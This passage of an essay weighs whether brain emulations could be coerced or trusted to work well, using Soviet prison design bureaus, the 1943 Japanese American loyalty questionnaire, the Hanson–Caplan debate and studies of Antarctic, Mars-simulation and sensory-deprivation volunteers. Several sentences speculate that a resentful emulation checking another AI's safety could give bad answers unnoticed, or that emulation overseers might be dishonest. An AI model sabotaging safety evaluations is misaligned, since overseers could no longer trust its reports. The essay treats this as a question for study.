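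The Kazan bureau's work was more novel. Glushko's team developed a small liquid-fuelled rocket engine to give ordinary aircraft a burst of speed, and Korolev's group fitted it to a Pe-2. The NKVD officer responsible for the bureaus reported that the designers had needed original solutions because there was nothing comparable to copy. The engine exploded in flight more than once. Nuriev adds that specialists from the bureau flew in the test crews, so they had a strong reason to do the work honestly.

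### Why the prisoners worked hard

Release was the clearest reward. Nuriev calls the inventions a "ticket out", and on 27 July 1944 the government granted Glushko and Korolev early release. Prisoners had reason to believe the offer because they had seen it honoured. The Iofe Center's *Kerber Leonid Lvovich* shows that Kerber, one of Tupolev's engineers, came to the bureau from a northern labour camp in 1940 and left custody in May 1941. He stayed at the bureau as a civilian employee and became Tupolev's deputy in 1953.

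The prisoners were driven by fear as well as hope. A man who had mined gold in Kolyma knew that the NKVD could send him back if he disappointed it. But fear cannot explain everything the prisoners did. Kopelev was still a convinced communist during his imprisonment. In his memoirs he describes helping the police identify, from a voice recording, an official who had telephoned the American embassy to warn it about a Soviet atomic spy. After Germany invaded in June 1941, many engineers also had an ordinary patriotic motive, because the bombers they designed would help defend their own families.

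The remaining motive was the work itself. Shevyrin, in *Unknown pages of scientists 'courts special design offices*, writes that prisoners in the Perm region remained highly creative through brutal interrogations and years of captivity. An engineer who had spent his life on aircraft could either design them or cut timber, and he might choose design without any love for the government he worked for.

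Historians cannot say how much each motive contributed, because nearly every prisoner had all of them at once. Memoirs don't settle the question, because a former inmate who became a celebrated designer would rather remember serving his country than being afraid, while one who turned against the regime might prefer to remember the fear. Kopelev later became a dissident, as did Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb as a free man. Both had served the government willingly for years, but that service did not guarantee they would stay loyal.

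### Whether free engineers would have done better

*Korolev Crater and Stalin's Weirdly Successful Tyranny* concludes that threatening to send people back to Kolyma can motivate good work as effectively as respecting them does. The evidence does not support a claim that strong. The NKVD compiled the list of twenty successes itself, and had every reason to make its bureaus look good. Its prisoners included some of the country's most gifted engineers, working with generous funds on a few urgent tasks, so they should have outperformed an average peacetime team. Free designers did at least as well during the same war. Sergei Ilyushin's bureau, which was outside the prison system, designed the Il-2 attack aircraft, of which Soviet factories built some 36,000.

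Alexei Charomsky worked on the same aircraft diesel engine before and after his arrest. His original design had roughly the power of its German rival, but faults appeared in production. The factory blamed the design, the design institute blamed the factory, and the police arrested Charomsky and several assistants. The NKVD then put him in charge of a prison bureau to fix the engine. His team built and tested improved versions between 1939 and 1941, and a later version went into long-range bombers after his release. Prison had not ruined his ability, but he might have made the same improvements sooner if nobody had arrested him. The arrest also gave other engineers a reason to hide dangerous faults or blame someone else for them.

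The losses look greater for the prison system as a whole. The engineers it shot produced no more designs, and Korolev produced none while he was mining gold. His greatest achievements, the first intercontinental missile and the first satellite, came after his release, although the state still watched him closely and kept his identity secret.

Even the "free" engineers worked under some coercion, because from 1940 Soviet law made it a crime to leave a job without permission. Miller and Smith (2015), in *In the shadow of the Gulag*, model the camps as a way of disciplining the workers outside them, with the threat of prison doing what the threat of unemployment does in a market economy. Comparing a sharashka with an ordinary Soviet bureau therefore understates the effect of coercion.

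The bureaus show that mistreated people can produce skilled and original work for those who mistreated them. They are weaker evidence that such people can be trusted, because the NKVD could check the results. Its officers could not follow the designs, but they could see whether a bomber passed its flight tests. An emulation working on a bridge or a vaccine would face similar tests. But if it were checking whether another AI system was safe, a bad answer might go unnoticed for years, and Soviet experience offers little guidance on how a resentful expert would behave in that situation.

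### The loyalty questionnaire of 1943

An operator could ask an emulation whether it was still willing to serve. The American government tried this with its own prisoners. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, it removed people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and held about 120,000 of them in camps without first charging them with a crime. Two thirds were American citizens. Early in 1943 the Army decided to form a Japanese American combat unit, the 442nd Regimental Combat Team, and sent officers to the camps with a questionnaire to find volunteers. The agency that ran the camps wanted to release people it considered loyal, so it gave a similar questionnaire to every adult.

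Two questions caused nearly all the trouble. Question 27 asked young men whether they would serve in combat wherever ordered. Question 28 asked people to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States and give up any allegiance to the Japanese emperor. Many American-born citizens thought Question 28 was a trap, because giving up allegiance to the emperor would imply that they had once held it. American law barred their immigrant parents from becoming citizens, so answering yes would have left the parents stateless. Officials eventually reworded the question for the immigrants, asking only that they obey the law and not interfere with the war effort.

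Roughly nine in ten of those who filled in the form answered yes to question 28. The proportion varied greatly between camps, though the government had imprisoned all these people for the same reason. At Tule Lake in northern California, about four in ten either refused to register or answered no, compared with around one in ten elsewhere. Officials there explained the form badly, then threatened long prison sentences for people who refused to complete it, and soldiers arrested a group of young men at bayonet point. Some people who answered no might have answered yes if officials had been patient and had not used armed force.

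People answered no for many reasons. Some were angry about losing their homes and businesses. Some sons gave the same answer as their parents because they feared the government would separate families that disagreed. Others thought a yes would force them out of the camp and into a hostile town. A yes was not much easier to interpret, since people could also say yes out of fear. The government still treated the answers as a measure of loyalty. It turned Tule Lake into a high-security camp and moved most of the people who had answered no there.

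### Volunteers, draft resisters and renunciants

The Army hoped for 3,000 volunteers from the camps and got about 1,200. In Hawaii, where the government had interned only a small fraction of Japanese Americans, the Army asked for 1,500 and nearly 10,000 volunteered. Hawaii had about 158,000 residents of Japanese descent and the camps held about 110,000, so volunteering was nearly six times as common in Hawaii. The two populations differed in other ways, and many recruits from Hawaii were poor young men who wanted to see the world, but imprisonment very likely explains some of the gap.

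The 442nd suffered very heavy casualties and became one of the most decorated American units of the war. People often cite its record as proof that loyalty can survive injustice, and the service of the men from the camps is good evidence of that. Many of them said they wanted to prove the government wrong about them and win their families a better future. But most of the original regiment came from Hawaii, not from the camps. During training, some of the Hawaiians visited a camp in Arkansas and saw the families of their mainland comrades behind fences with armed guards. Daniel Inouye, later a senator for Hawaii, recalled wondering whether he would have volunteered from a place like that.

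When the government extended the draft to Japanese Americans in January 1944, about 300 men in the camps refused to comply. The best-organised group, at Heart Mountain in Wyoming, said that its members were loyal and would gladly serve once the government restored their rights as citizens and released their families. A federal judge sentenced 63 of them to three years in prison after a single trial. A judge in California dismissed similar charges against men from Tule Lake because he found it shocking that the government had confined citizens as disloyal and then prosecuted them for refusing to fight. President Truman pardoned the resisters in 1947.

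These men would worry an emulation's operators more than a deserter. They accepted the purpose of the war and were willing to risk their lives in it, but they refused to fight on the terms offered, and the threat of prison did not change their minds. Someone selected for integrity might be especially likely to refuse in this way.

More than 5,500 citizens went further and gave up their American citizenship, nearly all of them at Tule Lake. Congress had made this possible in July 1944, but most applied only after the government announced in December that it would begin closing the camps. Many feared that officials would force them out into hostile towns or deport their parents without them. Openly pro-Japan militant groups in the camp also pressed their neighbours to renounce. Almost all who renounced later asked for their citizenship back, and about 5,000 recovered it, some after more than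 twenty years of legal work. That so many tried to undo their renunciations suggests that most had not acted out of a settled loyalty to Japan.

Volunteers, resisters and renunciants had suffered much the same wrong, but they differed in what they thought they could still get from the government. The volunteers expected it to keep its side of the bargain after the war, the Heart Mountain resisters wanted it to do so before they served, and many of the renunciants no longer expected anything good from it. An operator who had wronged an emulation could influence what it expected by admitting the wrong and putting it right. A loyalty test would not repair the damage and might insult the emulation again.

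### Hanson and Caplan on threatening emulations

Operators might not try to win emulations' loyalty if they could get good work by force. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined an economy run mostly by emulations, which he calls ems. They would earn barely enough to pay for their computing power and spend most of their time working. But he argued that their lives could be fairly good, because they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness. He added that pain is probably not much use as a motivator, since it is so rarely used to motivate people in advanced industrial jobs.

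His colleague Bryan Caplan replied that employers don't torture free workers because free workers would quit. Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany used pain freely on people who could not leave, and even Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed. An emulation's owner could threaten it with hunger, pain or sudden death, and the best way to make the threats believable would be to carry them out. Caplan does not regard this as a forecast of real suffering because he doubts that emulations would be conscious, but it would be one if they are sentient.

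Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, answered that slaves in those two countries were not known for their productivity. Threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and managers who want people to think carefully or take initiative use other methods. He thought the best guide to emulations would be the few hundred most productive people alive, none of whom are motivated by torture. Caplan agreed that camp labour was usually unproductive, but said this was because the camps were meant to crush enemies, not to maximise output. He thought terror would work for complex tasks too, and again pointed to the Soviet bomb.

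Hanson then reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*. The review distinguished "full control", in which an owner dictates a slave's actions and enforces them with pain, from "mixed control", in which the slave decides many details, rarely suffers pain and keeps part of the earnings. Owners tended to use full control for simple work such as picking cotton, and mixed control for skilled jobs. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economist Bradley Hansen (2016) objected that the review was too quick, and that some of its statements were wrong and others open to dispute. Hanson's conclusion about skilled work does not depend on every detail of the history, but a more careful survey would give it better support.

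He also expected the first emulations to be well-paid volunteers from a society that forbids slavery, which should give them some protection. But he conceded that if the law ever allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill every slave job.

### Measuring what a copy can do

Caplan's most original argument is that copying would let slave owners learn what each slave can do. An owner who does not know this will set some quotas too high and punish people for failing to do the impossible. With copying, an owner could start a few dozen copies, offer them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then threaten every later copy with horrible pain unless it did as well.

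In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, Hanson replied by imagining the boss of a galley. If the boss can watch each rower, he can whip the lazy ones. If he knows only how long the voyage took, he can't fully separate the rowers' effort from the wind and currents, so his punishments are partly random and give the rowers less reason to try. Complex work is like the second case, because an owner who knows an emulation's general ability can't tell from that whether it made a sensible decision on a particular day. Angry workers can also do damage that is hard to trace, and fear makes it harder to think.

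Caplan's test would have difficulty distinguishing low effort from bad luck. Suppose thirty identical copies try their hardest at a research problem and take between 5 and 15 days, depending on which idea each happens to try first. If the owner punishes every copy that takes more than 5 days, nearly all the punishment will be for bad luck. If the owner allows 15 days, a lucky copy can finish in 5 and idle for 10. Copying would give the owner a useful and very good estimate of the average time, but each copy's time would still depend on luck.

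Emulations are harder to supervise when they run fast. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey compared the owner of fast emulations to the owner of a sailing ship on a very long voyage. The owner could appoint other emulations as overseers, but would then have to know whether the overseers were honest.

### What the prisoners' records lend to each side

The sharashki are evidence against Hanson's claim that coercion suits only routine work. Designing rocket engines was about as creative as engineering could be in 1943, and the men who did it there could not resign. A government can therefore get excellent designs from skilled people it holds captive, so Caplan's claim about the quitting worker is right, though limited.

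But the NKVD got those designs without hurting the designers at their desks. To get rocket work from Korolev, it had to take him out of the mine, feed him and let him run a group. That resembles Hanson's mixed control, with release as the reward. The camps' harsher methods wasted labour even in construction. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* explains that prisoners from the prewar camps were too worn out to build the nuclear installations, so the government needed fresher, more skilled prisoners, who built quickly and well. The case favours Caplan in that the new builders were also captives, and Hanson in that they still had their strength.

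Caplan's example of the Soviet bomb project is less clear than he makes it sound. The leading physicists did fear for their lives, although Stalin reportedly told his police chief to leave them in peace, adding that they could always be shot later. Lateral also describes their curiosity, sense of duty, almost unlimited funds and belief that the world would be safer if America were not the only country with the bomb. Soviet spies had also supplied much of the American design, so the project's rapid success cannot show how much fear contributed.

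The Japanese American record supports Hanson more directly, because it concerns willingness. Far fewer volunteers came from the imprisoned than from those left free, and threats at Tule Lake seem to have turned doubtful people into opponents. Caplan could reply that the United States was a mild jailer, and that men who accepted three years in prison might have given way under torture. Perhaps they would have, since interrogators in Korea and China got statements from nearly everyone they pressed hard enough, but signing a confession takes no skill or judgement. Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, traces the whole dispute to Caplan's belief that competition would turn emulations into docile slaves because docile slaves produce the most. Neither historical case shows that. The Soviet engineers were far from docile in their work, and whether owners could get obedient emulations by scanning compliant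 people is a separate question.

The prisoners in both countries also had a reason to help that did not come from their jailers, because their homeland was at war. An emulation that did not care about its operators' goal would have no such reason. Its operators could still threaten it into designing an aircraft engine if they could test the engine and did not exhaust the emulation. They would be foolish to use the same threats on an emulation whose answers they could not check.

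## Volunteers in Antarctic stations and simulated space missions

Winter crews in Antarctica and the crews of simulated space missions are the closest match to the people an emulation project would recruit. They volunteer, and unlike the Soviet engineers, they know in advance roughly when they will go home. Their employers usually screen them for mental health. They then spend months in a small group with little outside contact, working towards a goal they accept. Much of the hardship comes from monotony and from living with the same few people, which an emulation is more likely to face than shellfire.

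### Mental illness during the Antarctic winter

Antarctic stations keep a small crew through the winter, which lasts six to nine months. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* explains that normally no transport can bring supplies or take anyone away during that time. In 2008 *The Lancet* published Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld's review of research on polar expeditions. According to a summary by the USC School of Social Work, where Palinkas taught, as many as half of the people on such expeditions may have spells of depression, poor sleep, memory loss, anger or conflict. About 5 percent have symptoms severe enough to need medication or therapy.

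Rates at individual stations are similar. Dev, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders*, a review for NASA, give a rate of 5.2 percent over an eight-and-a-half-month winter at two American stations, McMurdo and the South Pole, in the mid-1990s. Three Australian stations had a rate of 4.5 percent, and another count at McMurdo gave 6.4 percent. The review also quotes 12.5 percent from the McMurdo and South Pole study, but describes it in one place as the share of crew members who came to the clinic with a diagnosable disorder and in another as the share of psychiatric consultations that ended in a diagnosis. The second description is more consistent with the 5.2 percent rate.

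Dev and colleagues note that these rates are lower than the 9.5 percent they give for the general public. The comparison favors the crews because stations turn away applicants who are already ill, the crews' rates cover a winter rather than a year, and station clinics see only people who ask for help, while population surveys also include people who never have. The crews are probably healthier than average, but these figures don't measure how much of that is due to resilience.

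Winter seems to worsen mental health. Over three years, McMurdo's medical staff recorded 276 psychiatric consultations, more than half of them about sleep or fatigue. Per person, psychiatric consultations were about ten times as common in winter as in summer. Emergencies are rare, but in 2007 two men had to leave Antarctica after an alcohol-related fight left one with a broken jaw.

### Milder symptoms and benefits

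Far more people have milder trouble. Researchers call the usual mixture of bad sleep, low mood, poor concentration and quarrels the winter-over syndrome, and it is seldom severe enough for a diagnosis. HealthDay's *Polar Expedition Can Cause Mental Highs and Lows* reports that in one study Palinkas and Suedfeld reviewed, 88 percent of men and 77 percent of women had sleep problems lasting at least two weeks. *Antarctica challenges the new horizons in predictive, preventive, personalized medicine*, a paper from a Ukrainian station, reports that disturbed sleep, headaches and low mood affected 95 percent of the team in winter and about half of it in other seasons.

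People who complain about their memory and concentration may still work as well as usual. *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* cites several long simulations and Antarctic stays in which crews as a whole showed no decline on mental tests. Some individuals did decline, including people who were depressed, highly stressed or short of sleep. A crew average can therefore hide a person whose work needs checking. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* warns that monthly questionnaires can also miss acute episodes, which may start and end between them.

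Some winterers become emotionally flat and stop looking for stimulation. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* gave this state its name, and *Human social isolation and stress*, a review of research on isolation, describes it as a possible way of coping with stress. It may be sensible not to want stimulation when none is expected until spring. But somebody in this state might do routine maintenance well and have few new ideas, so if an operator wants original research from an emulation, its calm does not prove that all is well.

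Many people also enjoy the winter or are glad afterwards that they did it. Following Palinkas and Suedfeld, Dev and colleagues distinguish the pleasure people take in the place and the work at the time from the personal growth that comes later from having met the challenge. Many people ask to go back, which is good evidence that winter suits them, though people who hated it do not apply again. In a simulated mission, three people who spent 135 days in a mock-up of the Russian space station Mir similarly reported more self-discovery and less tension than during their training.

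### Six men on a simulated flight to Mars

Mars-500, the longest of these simulations, took place in Moscow between June 2010 and November 2011. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports on its crew of six men, aged 27 to 38, who spent all 520 days in a sealed set of modules. Three came from Russia's programme, two from Europe's and one from China's, and they had trained together. For most of the mission, they communicated with controllers under delays like those of a real flight. Halfway through, three men walked on an imitation Martian surface. The crew were paid and could leave at any time, but none did.

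Each man wore a wrist monitor that recorded his movement and sleep. Once a week he filled in questionnaires about depression, mood and conflicts. He also took a three-minute alertness test, once in the morning and once in the evening, pressing a button as soon as a counter appeared on a screen. The crew completed every scheduled questionnaire and alertness test, which is very unusual for a study of this length.

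Basner and colleagues concluded that only two of the six men had come through with neither disturbed behaviour nor psychological distress, even though the crew's average depression score was only 2.2 on a scale of 0 to 100 and there was no behavioural emergency. The table shows each man's average scores, all on scales of 0 to 100. The self-presentation scores come from a questionnaire taken before the mission, and a high score means that a person tends to describe himself too favourably.

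| Man | Depression | Stress | Tiredness | Favourable self-presentation | Main problem during the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 10 | 81 | Slept partly at night and partly in daytime naps |
| b | 0 | 0.3 | 12 | 69 | Drifted onto a 25-hour day |
| c | 0 | 22 | 42 | 56 | None |
| d | 0.4 | 1 | 9 | 56 | None |
| e | 12 | 31 | 37 | 25 | Symptoms of depression in 93 percent of weeks |
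| f | 0.5 | 32 | 42 | 81 | Worsening insomnia and lapses of attention |

Man e accounted for nearly all of the crew's average depression score, but his symptoms amounted to mild depression in only seven of 74 weeks and moderate depression in one. Man f averaged about six and a half hours of sleep a day. He was the only one whose alertness suffered, and he made 64 percent of the crew's missed responses and 48 percent of its false starts. Men a and b felt well, but their sleep schedules differed so much from the others' that on a real flight, either might have been asleep when the crew needed him. For a fifth of the mission, they were asleep while the others were awake, or awake while the others slept.

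The self-presentation scores make the reports of good health harder to believe. The only man who reported depression was also the least inclined to present himself favorably. Man a was among the most inclined to do so, and he reported no symptoms of depression and no stress in 74 weeks. None of his crewmates named him as one of the two people they talked to most, though he may have been as contented as he said. Man c does not fit neatly among the untroubled men either, since he was as tired as the man with insomnia.

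The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another. Two of them, men e and f, made 85 percent of the reports. Conflicts with mission control peaked around the simulated landing, when the crew had the most to coordinate with the controllers. An emulation's operators would have the role of mission control, so they should expect much of its irritation even if they treat it well.

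More than half of the variation in the men's answers reflected lasting differences between them, and these differences appeared early. Basner and colleagues suggest that a much shorter test might identify vulnerable people. Such a test would be very useful to an emulation project, which could give it to volunteers before scanning them or to a trial copy afterwards. But the early signs did not show how severe the problems would become, because e's depressive symptoms increased in the second half of the mission and f's insomnia kept getting worse.

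Mars-500 had only six men, too few to estimate how common untroubled people are. Two of the six were untroubled, which is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere between 4 and 78 percent.

### NASA's year in a mock Mars habitat

NASA has since run two simulations of a year on Mars, called the Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA). Each placed four volunteers in a 1,700-square-foot 3D-printed habitat inside a hangar in Houston. According to NASA, the simulations are mainly for research on the crew and are not rehearsals for a landing.

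The first crew entered in June 2023 and stayed for 378 days. Its members were a research scientist, a structural engineer, an emergency doctor and a Navy microbiologist, according to CBS News. Suzanne Bell, who leads NASA research on such crews, told Texas Standard that the mission was an incredible success because an "astronaut-like" crew had remained intact throughout and supplied a great deal of data. This shows that the four could finish the mission, but not how they felt during it.

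The second CHAPEA crew entered the habitat on 19 October 2025 and left on 31 October 2026. Loggins (2026), in *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, describes more than a year without windows, outside sounds or live calls to family. The crew tended crops, repaired the habitat and went on simulated walks. *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (Jspace News, 2026) reports that messages took up to 22 minutes each way and that there was no contact at all for two weeks. Commander Ross Elder told Kluger (2026), in *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation*, that adding a thumbs-up to an email could delay it by another four minutes.

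NASA planned two weeks of debriefing after the second mission and has not said when it will publish the results. For now, the mission mainly adds four more people who finished, making eight out of eight. Eight people are too few to rule out a high dropout rate. Even if three in ten such volunteers would drop out, there would be about a 6 percent chance that all eight finished.

A larger NASA project measured crews' mental health more directly. *Summary Results From the Assessment of Psychology in Extreme Environments* (Bell, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 people in 40 teams of three to nine. Some were astronauts who spent 150 to 350 days in space, and others took part in ground simulations lasting 45 to 240 days. Nobody reached a clinically elevated level of depression. Positive feelings declined over time, while bad moods and stress varied greatly between people and were tied more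 closely to particular events than to the number of days in isolation. This is among the best evidence that screened volunteers can stay well for most of a year, but it does not show that the length of isolation is harmless. An earlier presentation by Bell (2023) reported some signs of slightly rising stress in the 240-day simulation, the longest in the project.

### The crisis at SANAE IV

In early 2025, nine people were starting a 13-month stay at SANAE IV, South Africa's research base in Antarctica. In February, one of them emailed the authorities to say that a colleague had attacked the base leader and made threats. ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats* reports that the man was also accused of sexual harassment and that officials had him undergo a psychological evaluation at the base. *SA-Antarctica saga* (Modise, 2025) reported later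 in March that he was under investigation for physical assault and sexual harassment.

The government department that runs the base said it had activated a response plan as soon as it heard of the alleged assault. Princewill (2025), in *Fear in Antarctic base as research team member is accused of assault*, reported that the department had no plans to bring anyone home. SAnews' *Zero-tolerance for misconduct on SA Antarctica base* carried a statement from the department that all had been in order when the supply ship left for Antarctica on 1 February. Sunday Independent's *SA not removing Antarctic base member accused of assault* (2025) reported a different account from the base, in which someone had raised concerns about the accused man while the ship could still have taken him back.

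If this second version is right, his colleagues recognised the danger before the officials did, and the officials missed their best chance to act on it. People who live with someone may notice things that interviewers miss. The case also shows that one person can spoil a mission for the whole crew, even if the other eight are steady. An emulation's operators could pause a dangerous copy at any time without sending for a ship, but someone would still have to warn them, and they would have to take the warning seriously.

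### Excluding the unfit and finding the best

NASA's astronaut selection aims to screen out people who have a psychiatric disorder and to find those best suited to life as an astronaut. To screen for disorders, assessors rely mainly on a standardised psychiatric interview, supplemented by personality questionnaires. To judge suitability, they use another standardised interview, psychological tests, and field exercises where they can observe candidates' behaviour. Antarctic programmes also test winter candidates closely because, as *It’s just that uncertainty that eats away at people* explains, a station has a single doctor and limited medical supplies. But their standards vary, and some stations do not require psychological screening.

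Excluding unfit candidates is easier than picking the best ones, because the interviewer is looking for an illness that already exists. Picking the best requires predicting how people will behave in a place where most of them have never lived. Dev and colleagues accept that selection tests have limited power to predict later well-being, because people and their circumstances change, so NASA has re-interviewed its astronauts every year since 2008. Some astronauts hide their problems because an honest answer could keep them from flying. A volunteer who badly wanted to be scanned would have the same reason to hide problems.

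There is little evidence that anyone can pick out the best winterers in advance. In the study of McMurdo and the South Pole, the rate of psychiatric diagnosis did not depend on age, sex, education or whether a person had wintered before. The result for experience is particularly surprising, because a previous winter ought to be the best trial. With so few cases, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

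Every case of depression in that study was at McMurdo rather than the South Pole, which is smaller and more isolated. Dev and colleagues suggest that better selection may explain the difference. It could also be luck, since records for 1994 to 2005 show that 2 percent of South Pole winterers needed medication for depression, or about one person in most winters. Dev and colleagues also cite research in which people's ways of coping predicted depression better than their personalities did. That finding would favour selecting candidates by watching them deal with difficulties rather than by asking them what they are like.

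*Seleksjon av personell til overvintring i Antarktis* (Orre, Eriksen and colleagues, 2005) describes a fairer test of selection. Beginning in 1999, a project called Selection of Antarctic Personnel gave nine standard psychological tests to 290 applicants for British Antarctic bases. The people who chose the crews did not see the results and relied on their professional judgement. Low scorers could therefore still be chosen, whereas selectors who use a test reject them, and nobody finds out how they would have done. The project still could not show how applicants rejected on other grounds would have done.

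Three space programmes had approved the six men for Mars-500, a simulated mission that began in 2010, but four of the men still developed some problem. None had a breakdown, so selection may well have excluded the people most at risk. But it did not ensure that all six would do as well as man d, who was cheerful, slept well and was nearly twice as active as his crewmates.

An emulation project could select applicants much more strictly than an Antarctic programme because it needs fewer people. Suppose five of 100 applicants would become mentally ill during their service. A test that identified four of those five but wrongly rejected 20 of the 95 healthy applicants would leave 76 people, of whom one would fall ill. The rate would drop from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. A station short of good mechanics might be unable to accept the loss of 20 healthy applicants, but a project looking for one person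 to scan easily could. It is not known whether any test is that accurate for life in isolation.

### Known end dates and the third quarter

The crews in these studies generally knew how long their missions would last. One popular theory holds that this knowledge causes a dip in morale. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* describes the reasoning. In this theory, the novelty has gone soon after the halfway point but the end is still far off, so people struggle during the third quarter of a mission, whether it lasts six months or two years, and recover when they can see the end.

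The evidence conflicts. Some research on polar expeditions found that symptoms peaked shortly after the midpoint. At Concordia, an inland station, perceived stress instead rose throughout the year, and tension between people was highest near the end. A later study that surveyed crews monthly at McMurdo and the South Pole found that anxiety rose steadily over eight months. Basner and colleagues saw no third-quarter effect in Mars-500.

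Mars-500 shows how one man's bad few months can look like a general third-quarter slump in a crew of six. The crew's average depression score was 1.4 in the second quarter, 3.1 in the third and 2.8 in the fourth. Without the individual scores, these averages could pass for a modest slump across the crew. But most of the rise came from man e, and three of the other five never reported a symptom.

*Human social isolation and stress* treats discouragement at the halfway point as an unproven effect and mentions a suggestion that it may occur only when people know the stress will end at a fixed time. If so, setting an end date has a drawback, but that would be a poor reason to leave the date open. Antarctic workers faced more uncertainty during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the title *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people* suggests how it felt. No study here compared similar crews with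 and without an end date, so the size of the benefit of having one is unknown. But the good results all come from people who had an end date, so they give little support to a plan for emulations to serve indefinitely.

People in simulations can also leave early. One man quit a 1999 simulation in Moscow on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. His crew, unlike the Mars-500 crew, had not trained with the people they met inside. *Metabolomic signatures associated with muscle dysfunction during the SIRIUS-21 space analog mission* reports that one of six crew members left that later, 254-day simulation because of an injury. The Mars-500 crew could have left on any of their 520 days, and knowing this may have made it easier to stay. People wintering in Antarctica usually cannot leave until spring. Most of them cope anyway, so not everyone needs a way out, but the simulations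 cannot show how their crews would have managed without one.

### Terms of service that an emulation could have

Operators could copy many of these conditions by offering an emulation a fixed term, work with an obvious purpose, private quarters in a virtual habitat, and a few colleagues who had trained with its original before the scan. They could also provide bright virtual daylight on a 24-hour cycle. The Mars-500 crew lacked this, and it might have kept one man's sleep schedule from drifting away from the others'. Operators could record the emulation's sleep and alertness as well as asking how it feels, since questions alone would have missed half of the Mars-500 crew's problems.

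Running an emulation faster than real time makes some of these conditions harder to copy. If it runs a thousand times faster, an operator who takes 1.3 seconds to answer a message imposes the same wait as the longest delay in CHAPEA's second mission, and one who takes five minutes leaves the emulation waiting for three and a half days. Astronauts on the International Space Station talk privately with a psychologist or psychiatrist every two weeks. To keep to that schedule, someone would have to talk to the emulation every 20 minutes and slow it to ordinary speed for each conversation. The emulation would also live through the length of Mars-500 in twelve and a half hours, so leaving it running overnight and through the next day would go beyond anything these studies can support.

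Operators could easily let an emulation leave early by stopping the copy on request and running another. But the request has to work without their approval. Otherwise the emulation is more like an Antarctic winterer in June, who usually can't leave, than a volunteer in a simulated mission in Moscow, who can quit. The return home is the hardest condition to reproduce. Polar workers look forward to families and ordinary jobs, and some of the benefits they report come from looking back on the winter. If the scan has destroyed the original's brain, the emulation has no such life to return to. The operators would have to arrange something for it to do after its term, and tell the volunteer before the scan what that would be.

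## People cut off from their senses or their bodies

The crews in Antarctica and Moscow had few companions and monotonous surroundings, but they all had working bodies. An emulation might have a crude virtual body or none at all, and Dourado expects a human mind to go insane in that condition. Nobody has ever lived without a body, so the nearest human cases are volunteers whom psychologists cut off from sights, sounds and touch, and patients who think clearly but can move little except their eyes.

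### Students paid to do nothing

In 1954 Bexton, Heron and Scott, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal, published an experiment in which they paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, the students lay in a soundproofed, air-conditioned cubicle and wore translucent goggles that let them see only a foggy glow. Cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves dulled their sense of touch. A U-shaped pillow and the hum of the air conditioner covered most other sounds. The students got up only to eat or use the toilet.

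Some students lasted six days and others quit after one. *Time* reported that they saw visions that grew more complex over the days, and that one student felt there were "two of me". Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) add in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* that the students' thinking and perception suffered, and that they craved stimulation so much that they wanted even inane material.

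*Sensory Deprivation*, a psychiatric review from the same decade, considered these results alongside the experiences of explorers and prisoners, and concluded that mental stability depends on "adequate perceptual contact with the outside world". Doane (1955), in a McGill doctoral thesis, compared the visions to phantom limbs, the arms and legs that amputees still feel after losing them. On this view, a brain that stops receiving the signals it is used to will start to supply its own. If so, an emulation without a body might feel a whole phantom body that it could neither move nor make comfortable.

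### A release form and a panic button

The psychiatrist Martin Orne noticed that volunteers in the early studies typically began to hallucinate about two thirds of the way through an experiment, largely regardless of whether it lasted eight hours or three weeks. Lack of sensory input alone could not explain why the timing depended on the planned length of the experiment, but volunteers often knew that length in advance. Orne suspected that they were producing the symptoms they thought the experimenters wanted.

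*Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) describes how Orne and Karl Scheibe tested this in 1964. They put one group of volunteers through the preliminaries of a sensory deprivation experiment, but without the deprivation. These volunteers had a physical examination, gave a medical history, signed a release form and saw a tray of syringes and emergency drugs. The experimenters asked them to report anything strange they saw, heard or smelled, and showed them a red "panic button" that would bring immediate release. The experimenters told a second group that they were only controls. Everyone then spent four hours alone in a well-lit cubicle with food, water and an optional task.

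The alarming preparations alone produced many of the symptoms that other researchers had blamed on sensory deprivation. Orne cautioned that his experiment showed only that expectation can produce such symptoms. It could not show what real sensory deprivation does, because the participants were deprived only of company.

An emulation project could hardly avoid preparations of this kind. The volunteer would sign far more frightening forms than Orne's volunteers did, and would probably have read predictions that uploaded minds go mad. Some of a new emulation's early symptoms might therefore come from what the volunteer had been led to expect. An emulation might also hide symptoms. Orne found that volunteers want an experiment to succeed and want to look healthy, and that they care more about the outcome the more they have put into it. Someone who had given up a body for the project would have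 a strong motive to report feeling fine.

### Four days in a dark cubicle

The US Army paid for a much larger study, partly because of reports that American prisoners in Korea had lived in similar conditions. Myers and colleagues asked 551 newly trained soldiers to volunteer for four days alone in a dark, nearly soundproof cubicle measuring seven feet by nine. Army doctors had already screened the men for physical and psychiatric problems. Of the 401 who volunteered, the researchers chose 176 at random for isolation, and another 176 lived almost normally for comparison. The isolated men had a foam rubber bed, a chemical toilet and a refrigerator of liquid food, and could ask to come out at any time.

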